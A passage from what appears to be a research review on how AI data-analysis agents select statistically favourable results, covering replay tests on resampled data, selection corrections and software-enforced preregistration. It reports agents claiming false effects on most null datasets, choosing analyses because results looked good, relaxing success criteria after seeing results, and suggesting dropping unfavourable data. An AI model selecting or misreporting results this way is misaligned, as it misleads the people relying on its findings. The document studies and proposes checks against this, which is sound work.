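| Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated | 13 of 18 | 9 of 19 | −4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | None | +0.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | None | None | +0.2 |

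The table counts only reports that passed review. Gunsilius and colleagues read the −4.2 from a figure in the original paper, whose text gives −5.7. With either number, the persona effect was large in Sonnet 4.6 and absent in the two newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues propose a rival method, but they reproduced the effect with the original model, so a mistake in their procedure is unlikely to explain why it disappeared in the newer ones.

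The newer models still selected results. GPT-6-Luna ignored its personas here, but it led with a false effect on nearly every dataset in the null employment trial. Opposing beliefs may be a poor way to provoke selection in current agents. That is also a problem for the Agentic Bootstrap, which uses personas to get agents to try analyses that a neutral agent would skip. If the agents ignore their personas, the reference set may be too narrow, and ordinary results could look extreme.

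Gunsilius and colleagues also calculated an m-value for the estimate that GPT-6-Luna chose from its six immigration regressions. That estimate had a z-statistic of −2.63 and a p-value of 0.0123. For the reference set, they collected 811 analyses from 60 runs whose prompts described the user's team as pro-immigration, anti-immigration or nonpartisan. About 12% of these analyses had a z-statistic of −2.63 or lower, which gave an m-value of 0.23.

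Miao and colleagues would classify a significant result with an m-value that large as a "robust signal". But when Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on resampled data, it chose that analysis at 2.42 times the overall rate when the result looked at least as favourable as the reported one.

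## Replaying the agent on resampled data

An m-value compares different analyses of one fixed dataset, so it can't show whether the agent would have reported something else if the data had come out differently. To find that out, an auditor has to change the data. The simplest way is to rerun the reported analysis on data the agent has never seen. A more elaborate way is to rerun the agent on the changed data and check whether its choice of analysis depends on the results.

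### Fresh data and fresh seeds

Fresh data can't have influenced the agent's choice, so a sound test on them is valid no matter how much the agent searched. Reruns of GPT-6-Luna's programs in the employment trial confirmed this.

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) applies a similar check to agents that look for ways to forecast financial returns. Each agent received 700 months of simulated returns and eight possible predictors, then submitted a forecasting model. A separate program scored the model on the next 360 months. When nothing predicted returns, a test on those later months gave a positive result at most 5% of the time. When one predictor explained 1% of the variation, the test detected it in only 25 to 28% of the commercial agents' samples. A conventional regression test on the original 700 months found a predictor in 56%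 of samples, but it had a higher false positive rate of 8%.

Withheld data must also be independent of the data the agent used. In another version of the experiment, Liu built the series by resampling errors from real market data, so the same sequences appeared in both periods. Some submitted models exploited these repeats, which would have let them pass a test on the later months.

When an experiment collects data in batches, each new batch can serve as fresh data. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) gave eleven models experiments with no effect and let them revise an analysis program over ten rounds. Models that searched on the complete data reported a significant effect in 9.6 to 12.5% of experiments. When they had to commit to each program before seeing the next batch, the rate was 5.4 to 7.9%. Running those same programs on the complete data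 and reporting the most significant result raised the rate again, to between 8.8 and 12.1%, so the programs themselves did not cause the improvement.

A single failed rerun is modest evidence against a finding. In the version of the employment trial with a 6.2-point effect, GPT-6-Luna's analyses were significant on 67.9% of new datasets, so about a third of reruns failed. With no effect, about 95% would fail. A failure is therefore about three times as likely without an effect as with one. A failed rerun also doesn't show that the agent selected its result, since an honest planned analysis can fail too.

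In machine learning, repeating a run with new random seeds takes only computing time. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes an update to an agent whose success rate ranged from 0 to 0.86 across five seeds. An earlier draft based a negative claim on one unlucky training run that scored 0 out of 14. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a routine safeguard in which software measures how much scores vary between seeds, reruns the agent's best few configurations on new seeds, and counts an improvement only if it clearly exceeds that variation.

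New seeds don't help if the agent has fitted its method to the test data. The evaluator then needs data that the agent can't see, and telling the agent that such data exist may also change how it works. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote software to divide up recordings of Quran recitation. Once the researchers disclosed that they were holding some data back, the agents stopped memorising answers and a large difference between their raw scores disappeared.

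Fresh data are often unavailable. Nobody can rerun New Jersey's 1992 minimum-wage increase, and a survey of 46 countries may already include every country with suitable records. The user can withhold part of the data before the agent starts, but this reduces statistical power. In the employment trial, the planned test had 78.8% power with all 2,000 participants and would have had about 50% with half of them.

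### What current agents report on null data

The employment trial and Liu's forecasting task both show how often agents report effects that don't exist, but their rates are very different.

| Task, with no true effect | Agent | Share reporting an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Find "one compelling, defensible finding" in the employment trial | GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| Same | GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
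| Same | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Decide whether a model will forecast returns better than their past average | GPT-6.1-Terra | 44% |
| Same | Qwen3-32B | 35% |
| Same | Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% |
| Same | GPT-6.1-Sol | 16% |
| Decide whether a product experiment had an effect | Eleven models | 9.6–12.5% |

Much of the difference probably comes from what the agents were asked to do. The agents in the employment study were asked for a finding, whereas Liu's agents could conclude that nothing predicted returns. In the product experiments, the models could change only how they adjusted the estimate, not which outcome they reported.

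No model was consistently more careful than the others. Sol reported false effects more often than Opus in the employment trial but less than half as often in the forecasting task. Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. On a mixture of null and real signals, Opus gave a positive verdict 32% of the time when told that such forecasting was unlikely to work, and 61% of the time when told that earlier research had found a signal. An auditor who wants to know the false-positive rate behind a report therefore has to run the same agent on the same task.

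### Rerunning the agent on shuffled data

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) replayed GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 public datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). It analysed each dataset 100 times unchanged and 100 times after the researchers had shuffled every column independently, which destroys any relationship between columns. Between runs, they also changed details that shouldn't matter, such as column names or the user's stated belief.

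A positive conclusion required the average answer on the real data to be significantly above 50 and the answers on real and shuffled data to overlap by less than 20%. Five datasets met both conditions. On another five, the average answer was no. The remaining dataset, about schools in California, had an average of 55.8, but its answers overlapped by 28% with those on shuffled data.

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a yes lacked good support on 6 of the 11 datasets. The agent usually answered no on five of those six, so the main danger was to a user who ran it once and happened to get a yes. This was possible on every dataset. Even on shuffled data, the agent sometimes concluded there was a strong relationship. In some of these runs it misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

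Asking an agent to estimate a conclusion's stability was a poor substitute for the reruns. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual shares at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

These checks test whether an agent's answers depend on a signal in the data. When an agent chooses its analysis after seeing the results, its p-value can overstate the evidence, and these checks don't measure by how much.

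### How the replay method works

Gunsilius and colleagues estimate this by measuring how the agent's choice responds to the data. Their method has five steps:

1. Save the program that produced the reported result. Call its p-value u.
2. Draw random subsamples of the original data and run the saved program on each. Put those with a p-value of u or less in a favourable group and the rest in an unfavourable group.
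3. Start the agent afresh on subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt and a clean workspace.
4. Ask each replay to describe the statistical model and null hypothesis it chose. Then show it the original agent's description and ask whether the two match.
5. Calculate the share of replays that chose the original analysis in the favourable group, a₁, and in the unfavourable group, a₀.

a₁ should be larger than a₀ if the agent chose its analysis because the result looked good, and about equal to a₀ if it chose the analysis for reasons unrelated to the result.

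The corrected p-value is the probability that the analysis would give a p-value of u or less when there is no effect and the agent has chosen to report it. Without selection, that probability is simply u. By Bayes' rule, selection changes it to

p_sel = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

The denominator is how often the agent chooses the analysis overall when there is no effect. The *selection multiplier*, λ, is a₁ divided by this rate, so p_sel = λ·u. When a₁ and a₀ are equal, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. When a₀ is zero, the agent reports the analysis only when its p-value is at least this low, so the corrected p-value is 1 and the low p-value is no evidence of an effect.

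The subsamples have to look like ordinary data. Many resampling methods draw with replacement, which repeats some observations, and an agent might notice the duplicates and change its analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore draw without replacement. In early tests, agents noticed that the documented sample size didn't match the data and spent time trying to explain the difference, so the researchers began updating the documentation for each subsample.

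### The immigration result

In GPT-6-Luna's chosen estimate, a 10-point higher immigrant share of the population was associated with 4.6 points less support, on a 100-point scale, for government responsibility for the unemployed (p = 0.0123). Gunsilius and colleagues drew subsamples of 16 of the 46 countries, keeping every respondent in each country, and replayed the agent on 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable subsamples. It chose the same analysis on 79 of the favourable subsamples and 32 of the unfavourable ones.

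This makes a₁ 0.158 and a₀ 0.064. The agent's overall rate of choosing the analysis is

0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064 = 0.0652.

Dividing 0.158 by 0.0652 gives a λ of about 2.4, and multiplying 0.0123 by λ gives a corrected p-value of about 0.030. The 95% lower bound for λ was above 1, so the agent's choice depended on the results. The upper bound for the corrected p-value was still below 0.05, so the finding remained significant. The correction deals only with selection, so it can't show that immigration caused the difference in support.

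### Tests with known selection rules

When an agent follows a known rule, researchers can calculate the right correction directly. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and told it which rule to follow. On the full data, three of the rules led to the same regression, with a p-value of 0.026.

| Rule | Same choice, favourable group | Same choice, unfavourable group | λ | Corrected p | Exact value |
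|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the named regression | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative of the 108 | 32 of 199 | 23 of 200 | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 198 of 200 | 9 of 200 | 14.31 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

The right correction ranges from none to a factor of about 14, depending on which rule produced the regression, and a reader who saw only the regression couldn't tell which rule that was. The correction is surprisingly small when the rule is to report the most negative of 108 regressions. Many of the regressions use similar data, so when the named one looks good, the others probably do too, and its chance of being the most negative changes little.

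The exact values come from applying each rule to 20,000 subsamples. The close agreement therefore shows that a few hundred replays can measure an agent's behaviour on subsamples, but it does not show that the agent behaves the same way on the full data.

A simulation with 400 null datasets also tested that step, using the mechanical rule that picks the smallest of six p-values 80% of the time. Under this rule, a reported p-value of 0.01 should be corrected to 0.049. With 100 replays in each group, the test falsely rejected the null hypothesis 4.2% of the time and reached the same decision as the exact correction 98% of the time. With 1,000 replays per group, it falsely rejected 6.0% of the time, slightly more than the intended 5%.

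### Results on null and placebo data

For the null employment trial, Gunsilius and colleagues used subsamples of 200 from the 2,000 participants. For each dataset, they replayed GPT-6-Luna 240 times in the favourable group and 400 times in the unfavourable group. The replay test counts a finding as significant only if the 95% upper bound for its corrected p-value is below 0.05. The test cut the share of significant findings from 98% to 5.1% (5 of 99). With so few datasets, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%.

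The agent chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of favourable replays but only 0.31% of unfavourable ones. Where the researchers could calculate λ from matches in both groups, its median was 19. On 19 of the 99 datasets, none of the 640 replays matched, so the researchers could not estimate λ and counted the finding as not significant. Part of the drop to 5.1% therefore comes from cases where the method couldn't measure selection.

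Results were similar on real data. The researchers shuffled who had received the treatment in two published trials, one of a workplace wellness programme and one of a financial information video for mothers working in schools. They added an invented treatment to a third study, a consumer survey. They made 34 datasets from each study and removed details that might identify it.

GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect on 97% of the 102 datasets. After the replay test, 6 (5.9%) were still significant. The median λ was 22 for the wellness programme, 20 for the video and 10 for the consumer survey. The original problem therefore also occurs outside the simulated trial.

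### How many real effects survive

How often the replay test detects real effects also matters, because a test that never rejected anything would have no false positives. To measure this, Gunsilius and colleagues built datasets in which the programme raised employment at 12 months by 6.2 or 9.6 percentage points, and ran 240 replays on each dataset.

| True effect on employment | Planned test | Agent's own p-value | Agent's program on new data | Replay test |
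|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 98.0% | 4.1–5.9% | 2.0% |
| 6.2 points | 78.8% | 100% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 points | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

The table gives the share of significant results. The replay test was significant on 49 of 99 datasets with the smaller effect and on 2 of 99 with no effect. A significant replay result was therefore about 25 times as likely with the effect as without it, while for the agent's own p-value the ratio was 1.02. The estimate of 25 is imprecise because it depends on only two false positives.

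The published percentages imply that, with the smaller effect, none of the agent's 12 findings about unaffected outcomes was significant on the replay test. This is encouraging, but the true error rate in such cases could be as high as 22%.

Another option is to let the agent explore half the participants and then test its choice on the other half. If the agent always chose employment, this would have about 50% power for the smaller effect and 86% for the larger. The replay test had about as much power without that assumption. It also lets the agent analyse the full dataset, but it takes 240 extra runs. If a user can collect data from 2,000 new participants, running the saved program on those data is simpler and more powerful.

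### The minimum-wage study

Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. They asked agents to explore several defensible analyses of New Jersey's minimum-wage increase and lead with the most statistically compelling finding. GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had raised employment by 2.97 workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger's main regression, which was similar, had estimated a gain of 2.30 workers (p = 0.055).

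The researchers replayed each agent about 3,000 times on subsamples of 150 of the 410 restaurants.

| Agent | Reported p | Same choice, favourable group | Same choice, unfavourable group | λ | Corrected p (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.72 | 0.043 (0.052) |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 1.79 | 0.051 (0.058) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 1.98 | 0.053 (0.062) |
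| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 1.00 | 0.041 (0.042) |

All three GPT models chose their analyses based on the results, and none of their findings passed the replay test. Claude Sonnet reported the highest p-value, but its finding was the only one that passed, because it chose the same analysis about 90% of the time whether or not the result looked good.

Claude did not lead with the most compelling result in 97% of its replays. But it named Card and Krueger in 18.7% of them, so it might have been following an analysis it remembered. After the researchers disguised the data, λ was still only 1.01, though Claude still named Card and Krueger in 10.6% of replays. In the null employment trial, however, it reported a false effect on 74% of datasets.

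The p-values that GPT-6-Luna reported in the replays bunched just below 0.05. In published research, the number to expect in that range is unknown, but here the researchers could find it by running the original analysis unchanged on the same subsamples. They traced most of the extra significant results to changes the agent made to the specification, including how it measured employment.

The agent did not choose measures by significance alone. It counted full-time-equivalent workers without managers 39% of the time even when another measure would have given a lower p-value. A stronger model reviewed the analyses from the replays and passed 98.5% of them, so almost every choice was defensible on its own. A review of methods would have missed the selection, which appeared only when the researchers compared choices across many subsamples.

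### Why agents' own corrections fail

Correcting Sol's minimum-wage p-value of 0.027 for 26 specifications raised it to 0.70, but the list of 26 left out many analyses that Sol might have reported on other data. Sol's replays chose 129 distinct analyses, and 25 to 36% of the replays chose one that was not on the list. A valid list would have to include all of these, but multiplying 0.027 by just 38 already gives more than 1. Correcting for only 26 specifications therefore guaranteed nothing, even though it was enough to eliminate the finding. The replay correction raised the p-value only to 0.053.

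The number of tests is also a poor measure of selection. Claude Sonnet reported looking at about 30 results in the minimum-wage data, and multiplying its p-value of 0.041 by 30 would leave no evidence. But the p-value needed no correction, because Claude Sonnet's choice of analysis did not depend on those results. Correcting for the number of tests can also be too lenient when the agent rarely reports an analysis and chooses it mainly when it is significant.

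Agents apply these corrections inconsistently. Sol reported the same employment analysis on 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and made no correction in the other nine. Its own verdicts kept 30 of the 49 real effects, whereas a correction based on its behavior on null data kept 39. Some findings with similar p-values passed or failed depending only on whether Sol had corrected them.

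A user can instead tell the agent which standard to meet. Liu added an instruction to report success only if the agent would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every specification it had tried. False positives fell to 3% for Opus, 1% for Terra and zero for Sol. Detection of a real predictor also fell, from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 71% to 15% for Terra and from 59% to 6% for Sol.

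Opus did slightly better than a conventional test with a similar false-positive rate, which detected about 39%. Terra and Sol did worse than a test with a 1% false-positive rate, which detected about 25%. The instruction made all three agents cautious, but Terra and Sol missed far more real findings than they needed to.

### What the correction assumes

Gunsilius and colleagues assume that the agent describes its analysis accurately and correctly judges whether two analyses match, an assumption they call "trust your agent". This is a strong assumption, since Lee and colleagues found that 90 of 135 papers by agents did not match their code. Missing matches at the same rate in both groups would do little harm, because the ratio of a₁ to a₀ would stay the same. False matches are more serious because they can make the correction too small. With the average rates from the null employment trial,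 10.1% and 0.31%, the correction raises a p-value of 0.01 to 0.25. If another 1% of replays in each group matched by mistake, it would raise the p-value to only 0.08. For the minimum-wage study, the researchers had Sol check the GPT models' matches.

The method also assumes that the agent does not choose among ways of calculating the p-value after seeing the data. Two replays match if they share a model and a null hypothesis, even if they calculate standard errors differently. An agent could therefore try several kinds of standard error and keep the one that made its estimate significant, and λ would not reveal it. In Balaji and colleagues' map of agents' analyses, the choice of standard error was the one most strongly associated with the verdict. Gunsilius and colleagues leave an extension to later work.

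The original analysis also has to recur in the replays. A request to "find me something interesting" could lead to hundreds of different analyses, none repeated often enough to estimate a₁ and a₀. The 19 datasets without a match show that this can happen even with a codebook and only nine outcomes. A narrower question makes matches more likely but leaves the agent less freedom to explore.

The hardest assumption to check is that λ is similar in small and large samples. On the full immigration data, 13 of 20 reruns (65%) chose the original analysis, but on favourable subsamples only 16% did. Some difference is natural, because the agent first chose that analysis on the full data. The method also allows these rates to differ, as long as λ is not smaller on the subsamples than on the full data.

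That condition could fail if another outcome has a real effect. Suppose that outcome's z-statistic is about 3 in the full data. The agent might then choose an outcome with no effect only when chance made it look even better. In subsamples a tenth the size, the z-statistic for the real effect would average about 1, so the agent could choose the outcome with no effect much more often, even when it looked ordinary. The replays would then underestimate λ, and adding replays would increase precision without removing this bias. The null trial avoids this problem because every effect is zero.

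The method needs independent sampling units, such as the participants in a trial. Otherwise a subsample doesn't behave like a small new dataset. A user can keep everyone from one country together, as in the immigration analysis, but the method doesn't currently cover time series or spatial data, so it couldn't be applied directly to Liu's monthly returns. Even its use in the minimum-wage example is debatable, because all the New Jersey restaurants faced the same economy and the same wage increase.

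### Cost, and the runs nobody replays

At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 240 replays would cost about $400, 640 about $1,100 and 3,000 about $5,000, though the price depends on the model and the task. Running the saved program costs far less. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the program took to run. The researchers therefore sort all the subsamples into groups first and use a small pilot to decide how many replays each group needs. This cut the number of replays needed for a given precision by a factor of three to five.

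The same version of the agent must also still be available. OpenAI supplied Sol and Terra to Liu only under undated names, so the models behind those names could change. A replay of an old report might then measure a different agent's behaviour.

The replays also treat the prompt as if the user had written it without seeing any results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), which describes agents that help analyse product experiments, shows that users can easily violate this assumption. One user asked for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". In some sessions, the agent itself suggested dropping days with unfavourable readings. Replaying the agent with the user's final prompt would treat the removal as part of the original question. The company now audits completed sessions for requests like this.

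Runs that a user has discarded are harder to find. When Liu ran each agent three times on the same 20 null samples, each commercial agent's verdicts differed between runs on 15 to 30% of the samples, depending on the model. On each of those samples, a user could have reported a false positive by keeping only the most favourable run.

The replay test can miss this kind of selection completely. Suppose an agent picks its analysis at random, without looking at results. Its λ is 1, and the test leaves its p-value unchanged. If a user starts 20 such runs on null data and keeps the one with the smallest p-value, the chance of a false positive can be as high as 64%. An auditor could correct for this by replaying the user's whole routine, with 20 runs on every subsample. But the user would have to disclose the routine, and 640 replays would require 12,800 runs.

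## Whether plans fixed in advance would constrain agents

Replaying an agent does not reveal the runs that a user threw away. A plan fixed in advance could in principle deal with those too, because the analysis is chosen before there are any results. *Preregistration* means publishing a dated record of hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. Most of the evidence on whether it works comes from research by humans, and it favours detailed, enforced plans. Software could hold an agent to its plan more strictly than journals hold researchers, but agents make it much easier to fake a plan.

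### Results before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

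Choosing among outcomes could explain much of the drop. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to report that measure as the main result, the share of positive trials might have stayed close to the earlier 57%.

But other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a switch to tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, but ordinary care for heart patients may have improved, which would leave less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their design can't show what caused the decline.

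The dates are another reason for doubt, because ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and 18 of the 25 registered trials started before then. Their researchers may have fixed the outcomes before seeing any results, but they can't have registered the trials before starting them.

Registered Reports are a stricter arrangement, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the paper whatever the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 of these with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Registration is only one of the differences between the formats that could explain this large gap. Reviewers can improve a Registered Report's study before it starts, and guaranteed publication removes the reason to hide a null result. Researchers may also choose the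 format for hypotheses they already doubt.

Preregistration without these extras has a weaker record. When researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered, the average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which could raise their share of positive results without any selective reporting, but adjusting for sample size made no difference.

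This may be partly because many registrations commit the researcher to very little. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 papers on randomised trials in leading economics journals. Of the 83 papers they counted as preregistered, only 44 had a detailed analysis plan. They found no sign that registration alone reduced p-hacking, but papers with a detailed plan showed less of it near the 5% threshold.

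Economists choose whether to write such a plan, and some of the difference may arise because careful researchers are more likely to write one. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might disappear if journals required plans. They also defined preregistration broadly, counting any trial registered before its end date.

Researchers can depart from even detailed plans without fully disclosing it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. In 24 of them, the researchers departed from their plan in at least one way that they did not fully disclose in the article. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12). Claesen and colleagues had already set aside 11 other plans because they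 could not tell which version was final or because the plan lacked basic details such as the sample size.

Some of these deviations were trivial, such as typing errors, but larger changes are also common. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles and found that about half the studies had dropped a hypothesis and more than half had added one. In medicine, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* reviewed 27 audits and found that a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome.

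### A commitment that software can enforce

A researcher's plan is usually a few pages of prose that an editor may never open. An agent could make a much firmer commitment:

1. The agent writes its plan as a program that takes the data and prints a conclusion. The program fixes the outcome, exclusions, statistical model, standard errors and decision rule, so the agent can't adjust any of them later to suit the result.
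2. The agent posts the program's hash, its digital fingerprint, to a public registry, which records the date. The agent then can't secretly rewrite the plan to match what it found.
3. Whoever holds the data releases them only after checking the registry. This stops the agent from exploring the data first and presenting the result as a plan.
4. A system outside the user's control logs every run that opens the data. This stops the user from quietly discarding a disappointing run and starting another.
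5. The agent reports every departure from the plan, and an auditor compares the program with the report. This catches changes that the agent fails to mention.

Writing the plan as code avoids much of the vagueness that Claesen and colleagues struggled with. The agent can test the program on simulated data so that it doesn't crash on the real data. A coded plan also makes it harder for an agent to relax its criterion for support after seeing the results, as Alizadeh and colleagues saw Claude Code do. The agent could still describe the program's conclusion misleadingly, so the last step is still necessary.

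A hash lets the agent keep its plan private until the results are in. The agent should add some random text to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival could hash likely plans and look for a match.

The release of the data is the hardest step to secure. Many datasets are already public, and a model may have learned the results from papers in its training data. A model that remembers the published finding can write a supposedly blind plan that is sure to reproduce it. In the minimum-wage replays, Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes named Card and Krueger even after Gunsilius and colleagues had disguised the data.

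### Twenty sealed plans

Suppose a user starts 20 runs on null data and has each agent write a different plan. The user posts a hash of each plan, receives the data, and lets every agent follow its plan exactly. One result has a p-value of 0.02. The user publishes that plan and its result without ever mentioning the other 19.

The published report would pass almost every check, because the hash matches, the plan is dated before the data's release, and the agent followed the plan. Yet if the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is still 64%, the same as if one agent had tried all 20 analyses and reported the best. The commitment prevents each agent from choosing its analysis after seeing the results, but the user can still choose which agent's report to publish.

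A registry that lists all 20 plans together solves this. Readers can then correct for 20 tests by requiring a p-value of 0.0026 or less. They should also treat any plan the user refuses to open as a failure.

People can already game preregistration by filing many plans, and registries have some defences. AsPredicted flags near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*). An agent weakens the first defence because it can write 20 quite different-looking plans in a few minutes. A user can also spread the plans over several registries and accounts.

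Whoever holds the data is better placed to count the plans. A survey archive could require users to register their plans with it before it releases a dataset, then publish the list. Readers would accept only plans on that list, so a user who secretly registered 19 more elsewhere would gain nothing by revealing one of them. This would not work for a dataset that anyone can download, because the archive could not make access depend on registration.

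### Registering after the study is over

A heart trial takes years, so a registration dated before the first patient enrolled is good evidence that nobody knew the results. An agent can analyse an existing dataset in minutes, so a user could run the study first and register a plan that predicts its result a few hours later. The registry would not show that the study had already been run.

Brodeur and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. They wrote a plan for their study after collecting the test statistics but, by their account, before analysing them. Because they could not prove this, they told readers to regard the study as exploratory.

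In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) answers a related objection from Horton and colleagues, who doubted the value of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She argues that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because researchers can search through so many of them. She is right about the need, but the low cost also makes a false registration easy. Her template asks researchers to attest that they have not begun collecting data. As she acknowledges, this raises the penalty for lying but does not prevent it.

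A commitment is more reliable when it refers to something that does not exist yet. An agent could register a plan for next month's survey, or for a random part of a dataset that the archive will choose after the registration date. If the user already has all the data, the date on the plan proves little.

### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues found an ingenious source of something new. Researchers increasingly use language models to label text, such as classifying reviews or estimating calories from food diaries, then run statistical tests on the labels. A researcher can p-hack by rewording the prompt or changing the model's settings until the labels give the desired answer. Since the texts and the model both exist already, an ordinary preregistration proves nothing. Their protocol therefore commits the researcher to a model that no one has released:

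1. The researcher develops the procedure on current models.
2. The researcher registers the prompt, settings, analysis and a rule for which future models qualify.
3. The researcher waits for the first qualifying model and runs the registered analysis on it.

They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Those reviews predate widely available chatbots, so none should be AI-written. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose the day with fewer calories. Since nobody had intervened between the two days, the later day should have fewer calories in about half the pairs.

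Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They counted a combination as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs. They checked whether the combination still succeeded on the next model released.

| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | Still worked on the next model | Success rate of all usable combinations |
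|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 6 (26%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 12 (27%) | 24% |

The researchers also followed their protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok.

The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, makes the blocking look less impressive. In the diary task, a combination that had just succeeded did so again 27% of the time, compared with 24% for any usable combination. Past success therefore barely predicted further success, which suggests that most of the hacks were luck. The protocol removes the benefit of that luck, as a commitment should, but it does not bring false positives down to 5%.

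That is largely because 53% is a low threshold. Flipping a coin 100 times gives 53 or more heads 31% of the time, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a test at the 5% significance level would require 59%. They chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts. Only 2 of the 184 usable rates in the diary task reached 59%, and neither combination did so on the next model. In the review task, hacks carried over about twice as often as expected by chance, so some prompts probably bias several models in the same direction.

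The protocol worked reasonably well even against a researcher who tried to game it. It still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researcher registered the combination with the highest rate on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far. With models from only one company, it blocked at least half, although the numbers were small. It also detected real effects about as well as repeating the measurement on the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about 10 days.

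Waiting for a better model without committing to a procedure would not have been enough to prevent hacking. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 combinations, and a researcher free to search could try many more.

Thomas and colleagues suggest building the protocol into autonomous research systems, but they tested it only on models that label text. The protocol would do little for an agent that runs regressions. A regression of employment on treatment gives the same p-value whichever model wrote the code, so a chance pattern in the data would still appear after the change of model, and the agent would need new data instead.

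### Plans for experiments on agents and by agents

Unlike the other proposals, Vaccaro's template is for people who run experiments on agents, not for agents that do research. Such an experiment might test whether a language model shows a human bias. The researcher must specify the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, the settings, and how the analysis will treat refusals and malformed answers.

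She illustrates the need with *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Her simulation ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show this bias. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could choose three models that agreed and present them as evidence that the finding was robust.

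Two parts of the template would suit research agents well. In the first, researchers state how many prompts and models they tried during piloting and whether those results shaped the hypothesis. With an agent, this information could come from its log instead of depending on a person's memory and willingness to admit it. In the second, researchers who plan a robustness check must list every version in advance and report them all, so they can't test six models and report only the three that worked. Vaccaro argues for the template from experience with human research and does not test whether it reduces false findings.

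*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to an agent bound by its own plans. A Codex agent running GPT-6.1-Sol chose a research question, carried out the study and wrote a paper, with no scientific advice from people. It had to save each plan before running the experiments that used it. Its records included a hash of every file and were append-only, so it could add entries but was not supposed to change old ones. Fujimura also registered a rule for the whole series that every run that started would be reported and none would be repeated after its result was seen.

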